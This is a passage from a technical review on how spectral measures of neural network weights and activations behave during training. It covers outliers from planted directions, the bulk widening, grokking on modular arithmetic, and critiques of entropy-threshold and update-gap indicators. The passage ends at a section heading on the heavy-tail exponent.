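The linear theory works best when training starts from nearly zero weights, because each learned direction then stands out as soon as it grows. Most networks start from random weights that are not small, and training adds learned directions to that noise. A singular value that leaves the random bulk therefore looks like direct evidence that the network has learned something. For the simplest case, a single direction in pure noise, random matrix theory gives the exact condition for a singular value to leave the bulk, which depends on both the noise and the direction.

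### A planted direction in a noise matrix

Let $Z$ be an $n \times n$ matrix of independent random entries with mean zero and variance $1/n$. For large $n$, its singular values fill the interval from 0 to 2. Now plant one direction of strength $\theta$ in it:

$$W = Z + \theta\, u v^\top,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors independent of the noise. The planted term has one nonzero singular value, $\theta$, so one might expect it to stand out only when $\theta$ exceeds 2. It actually stands out once $\theta$ exceeds 1.

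To see why, write $s_i$ for the singular values of $Z$. A number $z$ beyond the bulk is a singular value of $W$ if $\theta\, g(z) = 1$, where

$$g(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{z}{z^2 - s_i^2} \;\approx\; \frac{z - \sqrt{z^2 - 4}}{2}.$$

The function $g$ equals 1 at the edge, $z = 2$, and falls towards 0 as $z$ grows. The equation therefore has a solution only when $\theta > 1$. The outlier and its squared overlap with the planted direction are then

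$$\sigma_1 = \theta + \frac{1}{\theta}, \qquad (\hat{u} \cdot u)^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{\theta^2},$$

where $\hat{u}$ is the top left singular vector of $W$. The right singular vector has the same overlap with $v$. When $\theta$ is at most 1, the largest singular value stays at 2 and the overlap tends to zero as $n$ grows.

This abrupt change is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché (BBP) transition, named after three mathematicians who described it for covariance matrices in 2005. The version for rectangular matrices follows from formulas that Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) derive in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*. For $N$ rows, $D$ columns and entries of variance $1/D$, the threshold is $(N/D)^{1/4}$.

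The table shows the predictions for a square matrix with $n = 1000$.

| Planted strength $\theta$ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0 | 250 |
| 1.0 | 2.000 | 0 | 250 |
| 1.1 | 2.009 | 0.17 | 248 |
| 1.5 | 2.167 | 0.56 | 213 |
| 2.0 | 2.500 | 0.75 | 161 |
| 3.0 | 3.333 | 0.89 | 91 |

Just above the threshold, the overlap grows in proportion to $\theta - 1$, but the outlier's distance from the edge is $(\theta - 1)^2/\theta$, which is much smaller. At $\theta = 1.1$ the outlier is 0.009 beyond the edge. The largest singular value of a pure noise matrix of this size has a standard deviation of about 0.008 across random draws, so counting outliers can't reliably distinguish the two cases. The stable rank of pure noise varies by about 2, as much as the change from 250 to 248.

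An outlier count therefore shows the transition late, as a step from 0 to 1, and a stricter margin for noise delays the step further. Stable rank curves down smoothly, without a peak or a kink at $\theta = 1$. When it has fallen by 10 per cent, $\theta$ is about 1.39 and the squared overlap is already 0.48. Effective rank, computed from the squared singular values, changes even less, falling from about 607 to about 605 as $\theta$ rises from 0 to 2.

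Below the threshold, none of these indicators detects the direction, but it can already be useful. Suppose $\theta = 0.9$ and the layer receives the input $v$. Its output is $0.9u$ plus noise of length about 1. The noise is spread over 1,000 directions, so its component along $u$ is only about 0.03. If the next layer projects onto $u$, it gets a signal nearly 30 times as large as the noise. A layer may therefore have learned something even if its spectrum has no outlier.

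Outliers that are obvious on a plot are usually far past the transition. If we treat the 512 by 512 layer that Martin and Mahoney trained as noise plus a single direction, the growth of its largest eigenvalue implies $\theta \approx 2.6$ and a squared overlap of about 0.85. The estimate is rough because the layer had several outliers and its learned directions may depend on the starting noise.

### Fluctuations that peak at the transition

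The clearest theoretical reason to expect a peak comes from phase retrieval, the task of recovering a hidden vector from the absolute values of its projections onto random directions. *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2020) reports training a single-layer network on this task and tracking the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A negative eigenvalue indicates a direction in which the loss curves downwards. In a run with 2,048 input dimensions and ten samples per dimension, the loss first approached a plateau. Around step 1,210 the smallest eigenvalue separated from the bulk, and the network then left the plateau and found the hidden vector.

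They repeated the measurement in networks with 512 to 8,192 input dimensions, varying the number of samples per dimension. Each time, they computed the Hessian when the loss crossed the plateau level. Beyond a certain number of samples per dimension, the gap between the two smallest eigenvalues began to grow, and the eigenvector of the smallest began to overlap with the hidden vector. The fluctuations of this overlap peaked at the transition, more strongly in larger networks, as physicists expect of a phase transition.

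This experiment does not show that a spectral indicator will peak during training. It varies the number of samples per dimension rather than training time, and its matrix is the Hessian, which describes the loss around the current weights. The quantity that peaks is an overlap with a known answer. In the planted-direction model, the largest singular value has no such peak. Its spread between random draws steps up from order $n^{-2/3}$ below the threshold to order $n^{-1/2}$ above it.

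Researchers rarely know the true direction in advance, so Park and colleagues propose training the same network from several random seeds and measuring how well the top singular vectors agree between seeds instead. In their solvable model, this self-overlap becomes nonzero at the same threshold as the overlap with the true direction. The method requires directions that mean the same thing in every run. This holds for inputs to the first layer but not for hidden neurons, which each run can arrange in a different order.

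The timing of the phase-retrieval transition also depends on network size. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues predicted a threshold of about 13.8 samples per dimension for infinitely large networks, but their 2,048-dimensional network succeeded with 10. Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024) explain this kind of gap in *From Zero to Hero*, using a slightly different loss whose threshold is 6.55. With between 1.13 and 6.55 samples per dimension, the Hessian at the random starting point already has an outlier pointing towards the hidden vector. An infinitely large network loses this direction during descent before it can use it, but a finite one can pick up enough correlation with the hidden vector before that happens. One with 2,048 dimensions succeeded with only 3.1 samples per dimension.

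In these runs, the informative Hessian outlier exists before the first training step, so it can indicate a direction that the network could learn. An outlier in the weights can appear only after the network has moved some way along that direction. The two kinds of outlier should therefore differ in their timing relative to the same event.

### The edge moves during training

The planted-direction model holds the noise fixed, but training changes it. Park and colleagues solve a case in which we can follow both parts. A student matrix starts with random entries of variance $\sigma_W^2/n$ and learns to copy a teacher matrix $uv^\top$, which has a single direction of strength 1. With unlimited data and step size $\epsilon$, the student after $t$ steps is

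$$W_t = (1-\epsilon)^t\, W_0 + \left[1 - (1-\epsilon)^t\right] u v^\top.$$

The learned part grows while the noise shrinks. For a square matrix, the outlier appears when the student has learned a fraction $\sigma_W/(1+\sigma_W)$ of the teacher, where $\sigma_W$ is the scale of the initial noise. This fraction is 9 per cent for $\sigma_W = 0.1$, 50 per cent for $\sigma_W = 1$ and 75 per cent for $\sigma_W = 3$. At a step size of 0.01, the outlier appears at steps 10, 69 and 138 respectively. Its timing depends on the initial noise, since the learned part grows identically in all three cases. The loss shrinks by the same factor at every step, so learning does not change when the outlier appears.

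In this model with $\sigma_W = 1$, the spectral norm falls from 2 to 1 by step 69, when the outlier appears. It reaches a minimum of about 0.83 at step 122 and then climbs back to 1. This minimum comes from adding a shrinking noise term to a growing signal, and it doesn't coincide with the BBP transition or with any change in the rate of learning.

The bulk can also widen. Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, model the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ as particles that drift, jitter and repel one another. In each step of stochastic gradient descent, the eigenvalue $x_i$ changes by

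$$\Delta x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{g_i^2}{x_i - x_j} + \sqrt{2}\, g_i\, \xi_i,$$

where $K_i$ is the drift that comes from the loss, $g_i$ is the strength of the batch noise and $\xi_i$ is a random number. The middle term pushes neighbouring eigenvalues apart. With learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $b$, the drift is proportional to $\eta$ and the noise strength to $\eta/\sqrt{b}$, so the balance between them depends on $\eta/b$.

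Aarts and colleagues tested this on a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer model of its data's covariance whose correct eigenvalues they could calculate. The learned eigenvalues were further from the correct ones when $\eta/b$ was larger, and the average spacing between the learned eigenvalues grew in proportion to $\sqrt{\eta/b}$. Batch noise can therefore cause part of a gap between singular values. This is a reason for caution with any indicator based on gaps, including the gaps between parameter updates that some researchers use to track grokking.

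They also trained a small transformer with about 210,000 parameters and fitted the Marchenko-Pastur law to the spectra of the key matrices in its attention heads. For one first-layer key matrix, the fitted variance rose from 0.34 at the start to 0.60 after 1,000 steps and 0.76 after 5,000, which moved the upper edge of the bulk from about 0.77 to 1.35 and then 1.71. An eigenvalue of 1.2 would therefore be well above the initial edge but inside the bulk fitted at step 1,000. If outliers are always counted against the initial edge, the count will rise as the noise spreads, even if the network learns nothing.

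Refitting the edge at every checkpoint avoids that error, but it requires enough eigenvalues. In the transformer that Aarts and colleagues trained, the tail beyond the fitted bulk held 15 to 25 per cent of the spectrum by the end of training. Each key matrix has only 16 eigenvalues, so the tail contained about three per head. They repeated the training at least 50 times to estimate the curves' uncertainty. They used AdamW, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes. Their derivation does not cover AdamW, so they present these results only as observations.

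### Outliers that disappear again

A widening bulk can also absorb an outlier that has already emerged. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) analyzes such a case in a linear network. The network learns from noisy labels produced by a teacher with a single direction of strength $\theta$. The inputs are strong in some directions and weak in others. In the main example, half of the input matrix's singular values are 1 and half are 0.1. The speed of learning depends on their squares, so the network learns 100 times more slowly in the weak directions.

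The teacher's direction first becomes visible through the strong inputs, and an outlier separates from the bulk. The network then slowly fits the label noise along the weak inputs, which requires weights about ten times as large. Coeurdoux and colleagues track the symmetric matrix $A + A^\top$, where $A$ holds the weights. The variance of this matrix's noise entries among the weak directions, multiplied by the matrix size, rises from 4 at the start to 200 at the end, and the bulk widens until it absorbs the outlier.

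A weak teacher never produces an outlier, a strong one produces an outlier that lasts, and one of intermediate strength produces an outlier that appears at time $t_1$ and vanishes at a later time $t_2$. The intermediate case does not occur if the inputs are equally strong in every direction. All three outcomes also appeared in simulations with input strengths drawn from a power law, so they do not require exactly two input strengths.

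In the intermediate case, the overlap between the outlier's eigenvector and the teacher's direction rises from zero at $t_1$, peaks, and returns to zero at $t_2$. Coeurdoux and colleagues treat the time of this peak as the best time to stop training, which gives a spectral account of early stopping, the practice of halting training before a network fits the noise in its data. They do not calculate the error on new data, so "best" here means only that the outlier's eigenvector matches the teacher's direction most closely.

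The outlier disappears at $t_2$ because the noise outgrows the teacher's contribution to the weights, not because the network forgets the teacher. That contribution is $\theta\, vv^\top(I - e^{-tXX^\top})$, where $X$ holds the inputs, and it only grows with time. The count of outliers goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, but the largest eigenvalue keeps rising with the edge of the bulk after the outlier has gone. The overlap peaks while the outlier is present, but computing it again requires knowledge of the teacher.

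Park and colleagues also describe an outlier that disappears, but theirs depends on step size. After a single training step, the noise in their student matrix has scale $|1 - \epsilon|\,\sigma_W$ and the learned part has strength $\epsilon$. For a square matrix with $\sigma_W = 3$, an outlier exists only for step sizes between 0.75 and 1.5. Larger steps overshoot, and the noise then grows faster than the learned part. The range is narrower when data is limited. Simulations with matrices of 12,800 rows followed the predicted curves. A plot of the largest eigenvalue against step size shows the outlier separating from the bulk and then rejoining it, but each point is a separate run after one step, so the plot does not show an event during training.

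### Do outliers point towards the labels?

The models so far are mostly linear. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (Cranston, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) examines a nonlinear network with one hidden layer. The data pose the XOR problem, in which each of the two classes consists of two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, so no straight boundary separates the classes. The paper studies the matrix of inner products between the hidden activations for different examples, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the activation matrix.

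With random weights, a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, and about as many examples as input dimensions, outliers can appear, but their overlap with the labels tends to zero. In a simulation with 5,000 examples and a signal-to-noise ratio of 36, the top two eigenvectors reflected the four clusters but did not separate the two classes. A further nonlinear step could recover the labels from such outliers, but a linear readout could not.

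Cranston and colleagues prove that any of three changes can produce an outlier that does overlap with the labels: a much stronger signal, far more examples (proportional to the square of the input dimension), or weights that already contain a strong planted direction. All three require an activation function with a quadratic component, which tanh, a common S-shaped function, lacks. Raising the signal-to-noise ratio in the simulation from 36 to 1,225 produced two more outliers, and the fourth eigenvector separated the classes.

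The two largest eigenvalues were then about 154 and 153, and they still carried no label information. The spectral norm and stable rank of the activations both depend on the top eigenvalue, so neither would single out the smaller outlier that aligned with the labels. An outlier count would include it, but would also include the other new outlier, which did not align with the labels.

Trained weights produced a similar result. Cranston and colleagues trained a 20-layer network for 50 steps on CIFAR-2, a two-class image task. By the end, it classified about 80 per cent of the test images correctly, and outliers had appeared in the first layer's weight spectrum. The researchers then fed XOR data through the first-layer weights saved at steps 1, 2 and 50. With the weights from step 50, the activation spectrum had four outliers, and the fourth eigenvector closely matched the XOR labels.

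This is good evidence that weight outliers can make nonlinear structure easier to read. But the network had never trained on XOR, so an eigenvector that matches a task's labels does not show that the network learned the task. Three checkpoints are also too few to tell whether the outliers coincided with any particular change in what the network could do.

### Outliers without useful structure

An outlier can also arise when the data contain nothing to learn. Cranston and colleagues fed pure noise through a random layer with a cosine activation function. The shape of that function produced two outliers at one setting of the cosine's frequency but not at a higher one.

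A small shift in the average weight has the same effect. In a 1,000 by 1,000 noise matrix of the kind described earlier, the entries have a standard deviation of about 0.032. Adding 0.002 to every entry adds a direction of strength 2, because a constant $n$ by $n$ matrix has one nonzero singular value, equal to the constant times $n$. The shift is only 6 per cent of the standard deviation, but it raises the largest singular value to 2.5 and lowers the stable rank from 250 to 161. A few oversized entries can also push a singular value beyond the edge, and some authors call the resulting outliers correlation traps.

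Training that goes wrong can also push singular values out of the random bulk. Park and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to predict age from UTKFace, a dataset of tens of thousands of face photographs. With well-chosen step sizes, the leading singular directions of the first layer agreed across random seeds and captured facial features. These directions differed from the principal components of the images, which are the directions in which the images vary most. With step sizes that were too large but did not make training diverge, the leading directions largely matched the principal components.

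They explain this by the form of the weight update, which multiplies an error by an input. Even when the errors fluctuate too much to follow the labels, the updates accumulate in the directions in which the inputs vary most. The leading direction therefore agreed between seeds in this case too, so self-overlap alone does not show that a network has learned its task. In the well-trained networks, many more directions agreed between seeds.

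Shuffling the entries of a weight matrix can identify some of these false positives. Shuffling destroys a planted direction but preserves the mean and any oversized entries, so an outlier that survives it reflects the distribution of the weights, not their arrangement. But shuffling also removes outliers that follow the principal components of the data, just as it removes useful ones. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare the singular vectors with the labels, or train the same network on shuffled labels and see whether the outlier still appears.

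## What do the rank measures do when a network generalises long after memorising?

Grokking gives spectral indicators a fairer test than an outlier count can. In one task, modular addition, researchers know that the network builds a Fourier circuit, and they can tell when it forms without computing singular values.

### The Fourier circuit as a target

A network learning modular addition receives two whole numbers, $a$ and $b$, and must output the remainder of $a + b$ after division by a prime $p$. Nanda and colleagues took apart a one-layer transformer that had grokked this task with $p = 113$. Its embedding, the matrix that turns each number into a vector, represented $a$ by the values $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for five frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The later layers combined these values through the identity

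$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and its counterpart for the sine. They then gave each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to

$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a + b - c)\big).$$

The correct answer scores highest because every cosine equals 1 there, while at any other answer the cosines take different values and partly cancel.

Nanda and colleagues built two progress measures on this description. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the five key frequencies in the network's output, and it falls as the circuit forms. Excluded loss is the training loss after removing only those frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit instead of on memorised answers. In their main run, memorisation took about 1,400 epochs and the circuit formed between then and about epoch 9,400. Weight decay then removed the memorised solution by about epoch 14,000,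 and the test loss dropped sharply only during this last stage. Most of the circuit therefore existed thousands of epochs before it showed in the test loss. Both measures require the key frequencies, which researchers can only read off the finished network, so researchers can use them to date the circuit only after training.

Each frequency in the circuit needs one direction for the cosine and one for the sine, so five frequencies occupy ten directions of the embedding. A random embedding spreads its energy over all directions, so a rank measure should fall towards ten. It could fall because the ten directions grow while the circuit forms, or because weight decay shrinks the others during cleanup. A rank measure can't distinguish these causes without the spectral norm, and neither cause would produce a peak on its own.

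### Weight matrices

In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) tracked the singular values of the weight matrices in a one-layer transformer as it learned modular addition. They varied the weight decay and the share of all number pairs used for training.

| Training data | Weight decay | Generalisation | Effective rank of the weights |
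|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | None within the training budget | No low-rank solution |
| 30% | 1.0 | Late and sudden | Falls as the validation loss drops |
| 70% | None | Gradual | Falls in a similar way |
| 90% | None | Without a long delay | Low-rank from the beginning |

Weight decay could explain both the fall in rank and the generalisation in the two runs with 30 per cent of the data, but the run with 90 per cent of the data reached a low-rank solution and generalised without it. Many of that network's singular values stayed above 1, so its low rank did not require small weights. The table has no run in which a network with strong weight decay never generalised. In separate experiments, Yunis and colleagues found that networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorise, ended with much higher rank than networks trained on the true labels.

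The evidence on timing is weaker. Yunis and colleagues report that the fall in rank coincides with the drop in validation loss, so it gives no advance warning of grokking. Their version of effective rank omits the exponential, which flattens the curves. They also divide it by the matrix's ordinary rank, so the largest possible value differs between layers of different sizes.

They acknowledge that low-rank weights follow directly from the low-rank Fourier solution Nanda and colleagues had already found. The result therefore confirms a prediction about modular addition, but it does not show whether rank falls at a transition to a solution that needs many directions. In larger networks for images, speech and text, effective rank also tended to fall during training, but less clearly and without a sudden transition.

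One non-spectral measure does peak during grokking. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss et al., 2024) estimated a network's complexity from how far its weights could be compressed after discarding detail that the loss did not depend on. Complexity rose while the network memorised and fell when it generalised. Effective rank probably can't follow the same path because it is already high in a random matrix, which leaves memorisation little room to raise it. Complexity starts low because a random matrix contains nothing the network needs, so lossy compression removes nearly all of it.

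*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), a companion paper to the work of Truong and colleagues on spectral entropy, gives another explanation for the delay, based on the norm, or overall size, of the weights. A memorising solution needs larger weights than a structured one, and weight decay takes time to shrink them. If the norm shrinks at a constant relative rate $r$, the delay is the logarithm of the ratio between the two norms, divided by $r$. With too little weight decay, the network doesn't reach the structured solution within its training budget, and with too much it never memorises. A fall in rank could therefore be a by-product of shrinking weights. But in the runs that Truong and colleagues measured, the norm rose during memorisation and then levelled off, and the checkpoints with high test accuracy had large norms. It's hard to see how a shrinking total norm could have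 set the delay in those runs.

### Activations: a threshold taken from the same runs

Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 20 per cent of the pairs for $p = 97$ and computed the normalised entropy of the activations on a fixed set of 512 examples. Entropy started near 0.78 and had fallen to an average of 0.609 by the time test accuracy reached 99 per cent, at step 14,360 on average. In a layer of width 128, this means the squared version of effective rank fell from about 44 to about 19. Using test examples instead of training examples gave nearly the same entropy values.

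They claim that entropy crosses a critical threshold of 0.609 before grokking in all ten seeds, but this can't be right, because 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of grokking in those ten runs. Individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Entropy was still falling when the networks grokked, so one that grokked at 0.654 had not yet crossed 0.609. In a second set of five runs, three also grokked with entropy above 0.609.

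The count of ten out of ten comes from a different rule, which dates the collapse to the first time entropy drops by more than 0.05 within five consecutive measurements. This happened 1,020 steps before grokking on average. The paper also gives 1,020 steps as the lead for the threshold crossing. The rule does detect an unusually fast fall. Before grokking, entropy fell by an average of about 0.012 per 1,000 steps, so a drop of 0.05 in at most 1,000 steps is at least four times the usual rate. After grokking, entropy kept falling at about 0.036 per 1,000 steps, about three times the average rate before grokking.

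So the activation entropy does seem to step down, and the step spans the jump in test accuracy. How far it leads is uncertain, because Truong and colleagues date grokking by the end of the climb in accuracy, so a step that began with the climb would also count as a lead. On a harder task, composing permutations of five objects, the rule detected a collapse before grokking in only five of ten seeds. They attribute this to how quickly those networks grokked.

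Entropy has no trough at grokking, because it was still falling when the measurements ended. It fell only 0.039 further after grokking, which implies that the measurements ended roughly 1,100 steps later. Other researchers have trained networks for about ten million steps, seen test accuracy collapse again, and studied this collapse with the heavy-tail exponent.

Truong and colleagues also use the distance to the threshold to forecast how many steps remain:

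$$\Delta T = 245{,}000\,(\tilde{H} - 0.609)^{1.65},$$

where $\tilde{H}$ is the current entropy. The formula explains about 54 per cent of the variance in the remaining time. They report an average error of 4.1 per cent, but they measured it one step before grokking, when any formula that returns a small number is almost right. At the starting entropy of 0.78 the formula returns about 13,300 steps, close to the average grokking time, so its early forecasts suit any typical run. For an individual run, the 95 per cent interval is about 6,000 steps either way.

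Entropy does appear to predict the time left before grokking better than the number of elapsed steps does. For the five runs in the second set, whose grokking times the paper lists, a straight line in elapsed steps would explain only about 12 per cent of the variance in the time left. The comparison is rough because the original fit used different runs and one of these five was unusually slow.

### Does the entropy follow the circuit?

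To connect entropy with the Fourier circuit, Truong and colleagues took the ten strongest directions of the activations and correlated each with cosine and sine waves of the correct answer. They then averaged the best match for each direction. This Fourier alignment started at 0.115, about the level expected by chance when each direction can match any of 96 waves. It was near 0.25 once the network had memorised its training data and reached 0.62 by the time it grokked.

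The correlation between entropy and Fourier alignment before grokking averaged −0.82 across five seeds. This is weaker evidence of a relationship than it seems, because any two curves that drift in opposite directions correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. The correlations' very small p-values were also calculated as if successive checkpoints were independent measurements. Correlating the changes between checkpoints would be a stricter test.

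Alignment rose gradually from about step 200 until grokking, which agrees with the long formation phase that Nanda and colleagues found. The structure took 14,000 steps to form, so its formation has no single date that a peak could match. An indicator can follow the structure's progress or mark when it starts to determine the network's answers. Entropy seems to do some of both.

Truong and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP) on addition with $p = 41$. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below any value in the transformers, but its Fourier alignment never exceeded 0.052 and its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The activations had concentrated in a few directions, but those directions did not contain the Fourier circuit, so low entropy alone is not enough to identify the structure.

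But 80,000 steps may have been too few to tell whether the network would ever grok. In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii (2026) trained MLPs on addition with $p = 97$ that grokked after roughly 250,000 to 500,000 steps. The participation ratio of their deepest layer had fallen below half its starting value by step 15,000 to 25,000. At step 80,000, these networks would also have looked like cases of collapse without grokking. The two experiments used different networks, data shares and weight decay, so the MLP trained by Truong and colleagues might still never have grokked, but their result can't yet count as a false alarm.

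An indicator that moves more than 200,000 steps before a transition is not much use for dating it. Kazanskii also describes the participation ratio as staying high for most of training and collapsing sharply near grokking. Both descriptions can be true if the ratio fell by half early and then dropped again much later. The indicator would be extremely early if the first drop is counted as the collapse, and on time if the second is.

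### Changing the rank on purpose

If falling rank helps to cause generalisation, then keeping rank high should delay grokking and lowering it should make grokking happen sooner. Researchers have tried both interventions.

Truong and colleagues tried to keep entropy from falling by mixing activations during training. They replaced each activation vector $z_i$ with $0.9 z_i + 0.1 z_j$, where $z_j$ came from another example in the batch, and averaged the loss on the mixed and unmixed vectors. All ten runs still grokked, but about 5,020 steps later on average. This delay had a p-value of 0.044 in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. They then ran 30 more seeds, also rescaling the weights to keep the norm on its usual course. Of these, 28 grokked, with an average delay of 8,304 steps and a p-value of 0.00005.

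Truong and colleagues conclude that entropy, not the norm, is the main driver of the delay. However, when the paired examples are unrelated, mixing multiplies the activation covariance by $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, which shrinks all eigenvalues by the same factor and leaves the normalised entropy unchanged. Any effect on entropy must therefore come from how the network adapts to noisier activations, and that noise could delay grokking for other reasons. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out such side effects.

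The runs with a matched norm don't settle the matter, because rescaling may have caused part of the longer delay and no runs tested rescaling without mixing. All ten networks with mixing reportedly grokked, even though mixing kept their entropy from falling below the threshold. Taken literally, this means that a network can grok without crossing the threshold.

Kazanskii pushed rank down instead, by adding a penalty to the loss:

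$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{j > d^*} \mu_j^{(\ell)},$$

where $\mu_j^{(\ell)}$ is the $j$-th largest eigenvalue of the activation covariance in layer $\ell$. The penalty leaves the $d^*$ strongest directions alone and discourages variance in all the others. In the main MLP experiments it switched on at step 2,000 and reached full strength 333 steps later. The table gives the average number of steps to grokking.

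| Task | MLP | MLP with penalty | Transformer | Transformer with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 362,100 | 6,900 | 66,400 | 33,000 |
| Modular division | 330,900 | 8,400 | 89,400 | 48,700 |
| Composing permutations | 300,200 | 12,800 | 72,600 | 48,900 |

These are the best settings from a search, which favours the penalised runs, but choosing the best settings could hardly produce a fifty-fold difference. The penalty clearly speeds up grokking in MLPs and has a smaller effect in transformers.

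It is less clear that low rank is the reason. In the MLPs trained on addition, the best value of $d^*$ was 64, half the width of the layer, and limits of 8 or fewer directions made grokking slower and less reliable. If networks grokked because their activations occupied few directions, tighter limits should have helped. Also, because the penalty is a sum of variances, a network can reduce it by making its activations smaller, unless its normalisation layers prevent this. Penalising the total variance by the same amount would separate the effect of smaller activations from that of low rank.

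Kazanskii points out that the collapse in dimension also came before grokking in the penalised runs, but the experiment's design almost guarantees this order. The participation ratio halved at about step 2,300, while the penalty was still reaching full strength, and grokking followed at about step 6,800. The ratio then partly recovered, leaving an obvious trough in the curves at a time the experimenter had chosen.

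According to Truong and colleagues, DeMoss and colleagues instead penalised the entropy of the weights' singular values and found that this induced grokking. This is further evidence that pushing a network towards low rank can help on these tasks, but it does not show that a spontaneous fall in rank has the same effect.

Delaying grokking is easier than accelerating it, since almost any disturbance can slow a network down. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a similar pattern for interventions on training dynamics. Suppression delayed or prevented grokking on all three task families. Boosting had no effect on modular arithmetic but made grokking 40 to 50 per cent faster on Dyck-1, a language of balanced brackets. On SCAN, where a network translates commands into sequences of actions, a mild boost helped and a strong one prevented grokking. The paper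 says the mild boost made grokking on SCAN 32 per cent faster than in the fastest ordinary run, but its step counts (8,500 with the boost and 9,500 without) give 11 per cent.

### Updates

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) computes the singular values of a matrix whose rows are the updates between checkpoints, over a window of $W$ consecutive updates. For grokking, the main indicator is again the gap between the second and third squared singular values, $\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_3^2$. According to the abstract, the gap changed before every grokking event, in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and 1 of 24 without.

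These are counts of runs that grokked. Grokking and weight decay almost always occurred together, so the counts can't separate their effects on the gap. The exception was a network that grokked late without weight decay, and its gap fell too. But on Dyck-1 and SCAN, the gap also shrank in the runs that never grokked, and Xu distinguishes these runs only by their gradual decline.

The tables compare the gap early in training with the gap at the grokking step, so they don't show that the gap falls before grokking either. In the modular arithmetic runs, the gap fell 40-fold on average, but this could be simply because the updates became 6.3 times smaller.

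The weights of the Dyck-1 networks changed much more. Xu tracked the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest in the query matrices of the attention heads. This ratio was between 1.09 and 1.19 when the networks grokked and between 1,756 and 3,187 at the end of training. Most of the increase came after the networks had generalised, as weight decay drove the second singular value towards zero. Dating the transition by the largest change in the spectrum would therefore place it too late.

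In modular arithmetic, by contrast, the gap between the second and third eigenvalues of the attention weights narrowed by a factor of 6.6 on average before grokking. Xu counts both the widening gap and the narrowing one as successful predictions of the theory. The theory is hard to contradict because it allows a choice of gaps and a change in either direction.

### A lead that depends on the window

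Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, applied the method to language models and compared the spectrum with validation loss. In a 51-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, the ratio $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ rose from about 1.2 to a peak of between 1.6 and 1.9, stayed high from roughly step 5,000 to step 7,000, and fell below 1.2 near step 7,500 in all four seeds. However, 70 to 80 per cent of the improvement in loss came while the ratio was still rising, so the peak followed most of the learning. Xu did not identify any structure that formed at the peak, and the peak's similar timing in every seed could come from the shared training schedule.

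In the second model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Xu switched the training text at step 17,800, and the ratio $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ shifted within 200 to 400 steps. The learning rate schedule changed at the same step, so the ratio may have responded to that instead of the new text. Both were changes in the training conditions, and nobody showed that the network formed a new structure then.

Whether the spectrum leads or follows the loss depends on the length of the window. The table gives the spectral ratio's lead over the loss in checkpoints, which are 200 steps apart. A negative number means that the loss leads.

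| Updates in the window | Steps covered | TinyStories model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | −1 | −1 |
| 15 | 3,000 | −2 | Not reported |
| 20 | 4,000 | +1 | 0 |
| 25 | 5,000 | +4 | Not reported |
| 30 | 6,000 | Not reported | +2 |

The four-checkpoint lead comes with a correlation of only −0.15. For GPT-2, the ratio also changes with the number of updates, from $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ with 10 to $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ with 20 and 30. Xu also tested whether past values of the loss improve predictions of the ratio, and vice versa. With 10 updates, the loss predicted the ratio much better than the ratio predicted the loss. With 20, the ratio was the better predictor. With 30, both directions were significant, but the p-value was smaller for the loss predicting the ratio. There were only about 50 checkpoints, and Xu advises caution with these p-values.

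The reversal may come from how the windows are labelled. Xu attributes it to longer windows taking in more of the training history, but a window that ends at the current step should react later as it gets longer, and the opposite happened. Xu defines each window by its first update, so the value for checkpoint $t$ uses updates from as many as $W - 1$ checkpoints later. If the comparison with the loss uses the same labels, the indicator includes information from the future, and longer windows include more of it. With a window of 20, labelling each value by its last update instead would turn the one-checkpoint lead in the TinyStories model into a lag of 18 checkpoints, or 3,600 steps. The leads of 600 to 1,700 steps that Xu cites for grokking need the same check, because nobody can compute the indicator until the last update in the window has happened.

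## Does the heavy-tail exponent mark real changes in what a network has learned?

Calculating the heavy-tail exponent, alpha, does not require a window of updates, but it does require choosing where the tail of the spectrum begins. Its proponents hold that a layer is at its best when alpha is 2, whatever the network, data or optimizer, which is a bolder claim than anyone makes for the rank measures. They take a lower alpha to mean that the layer has overfitted, or learned quirks of its training data that do not carry over to new data. If they are right, researchers could use alpha to tell from the weights alone when a network starts to generalise and when it later loses that ability.

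Charles Martin develops WeightWatcher, the open-source program used to compute the alpha values in the training experiments below. He also wrote or co-wrote every study below that supports the boundary at 2, so independent replications would be especially useful.

### The phases and the range from 2 to 6

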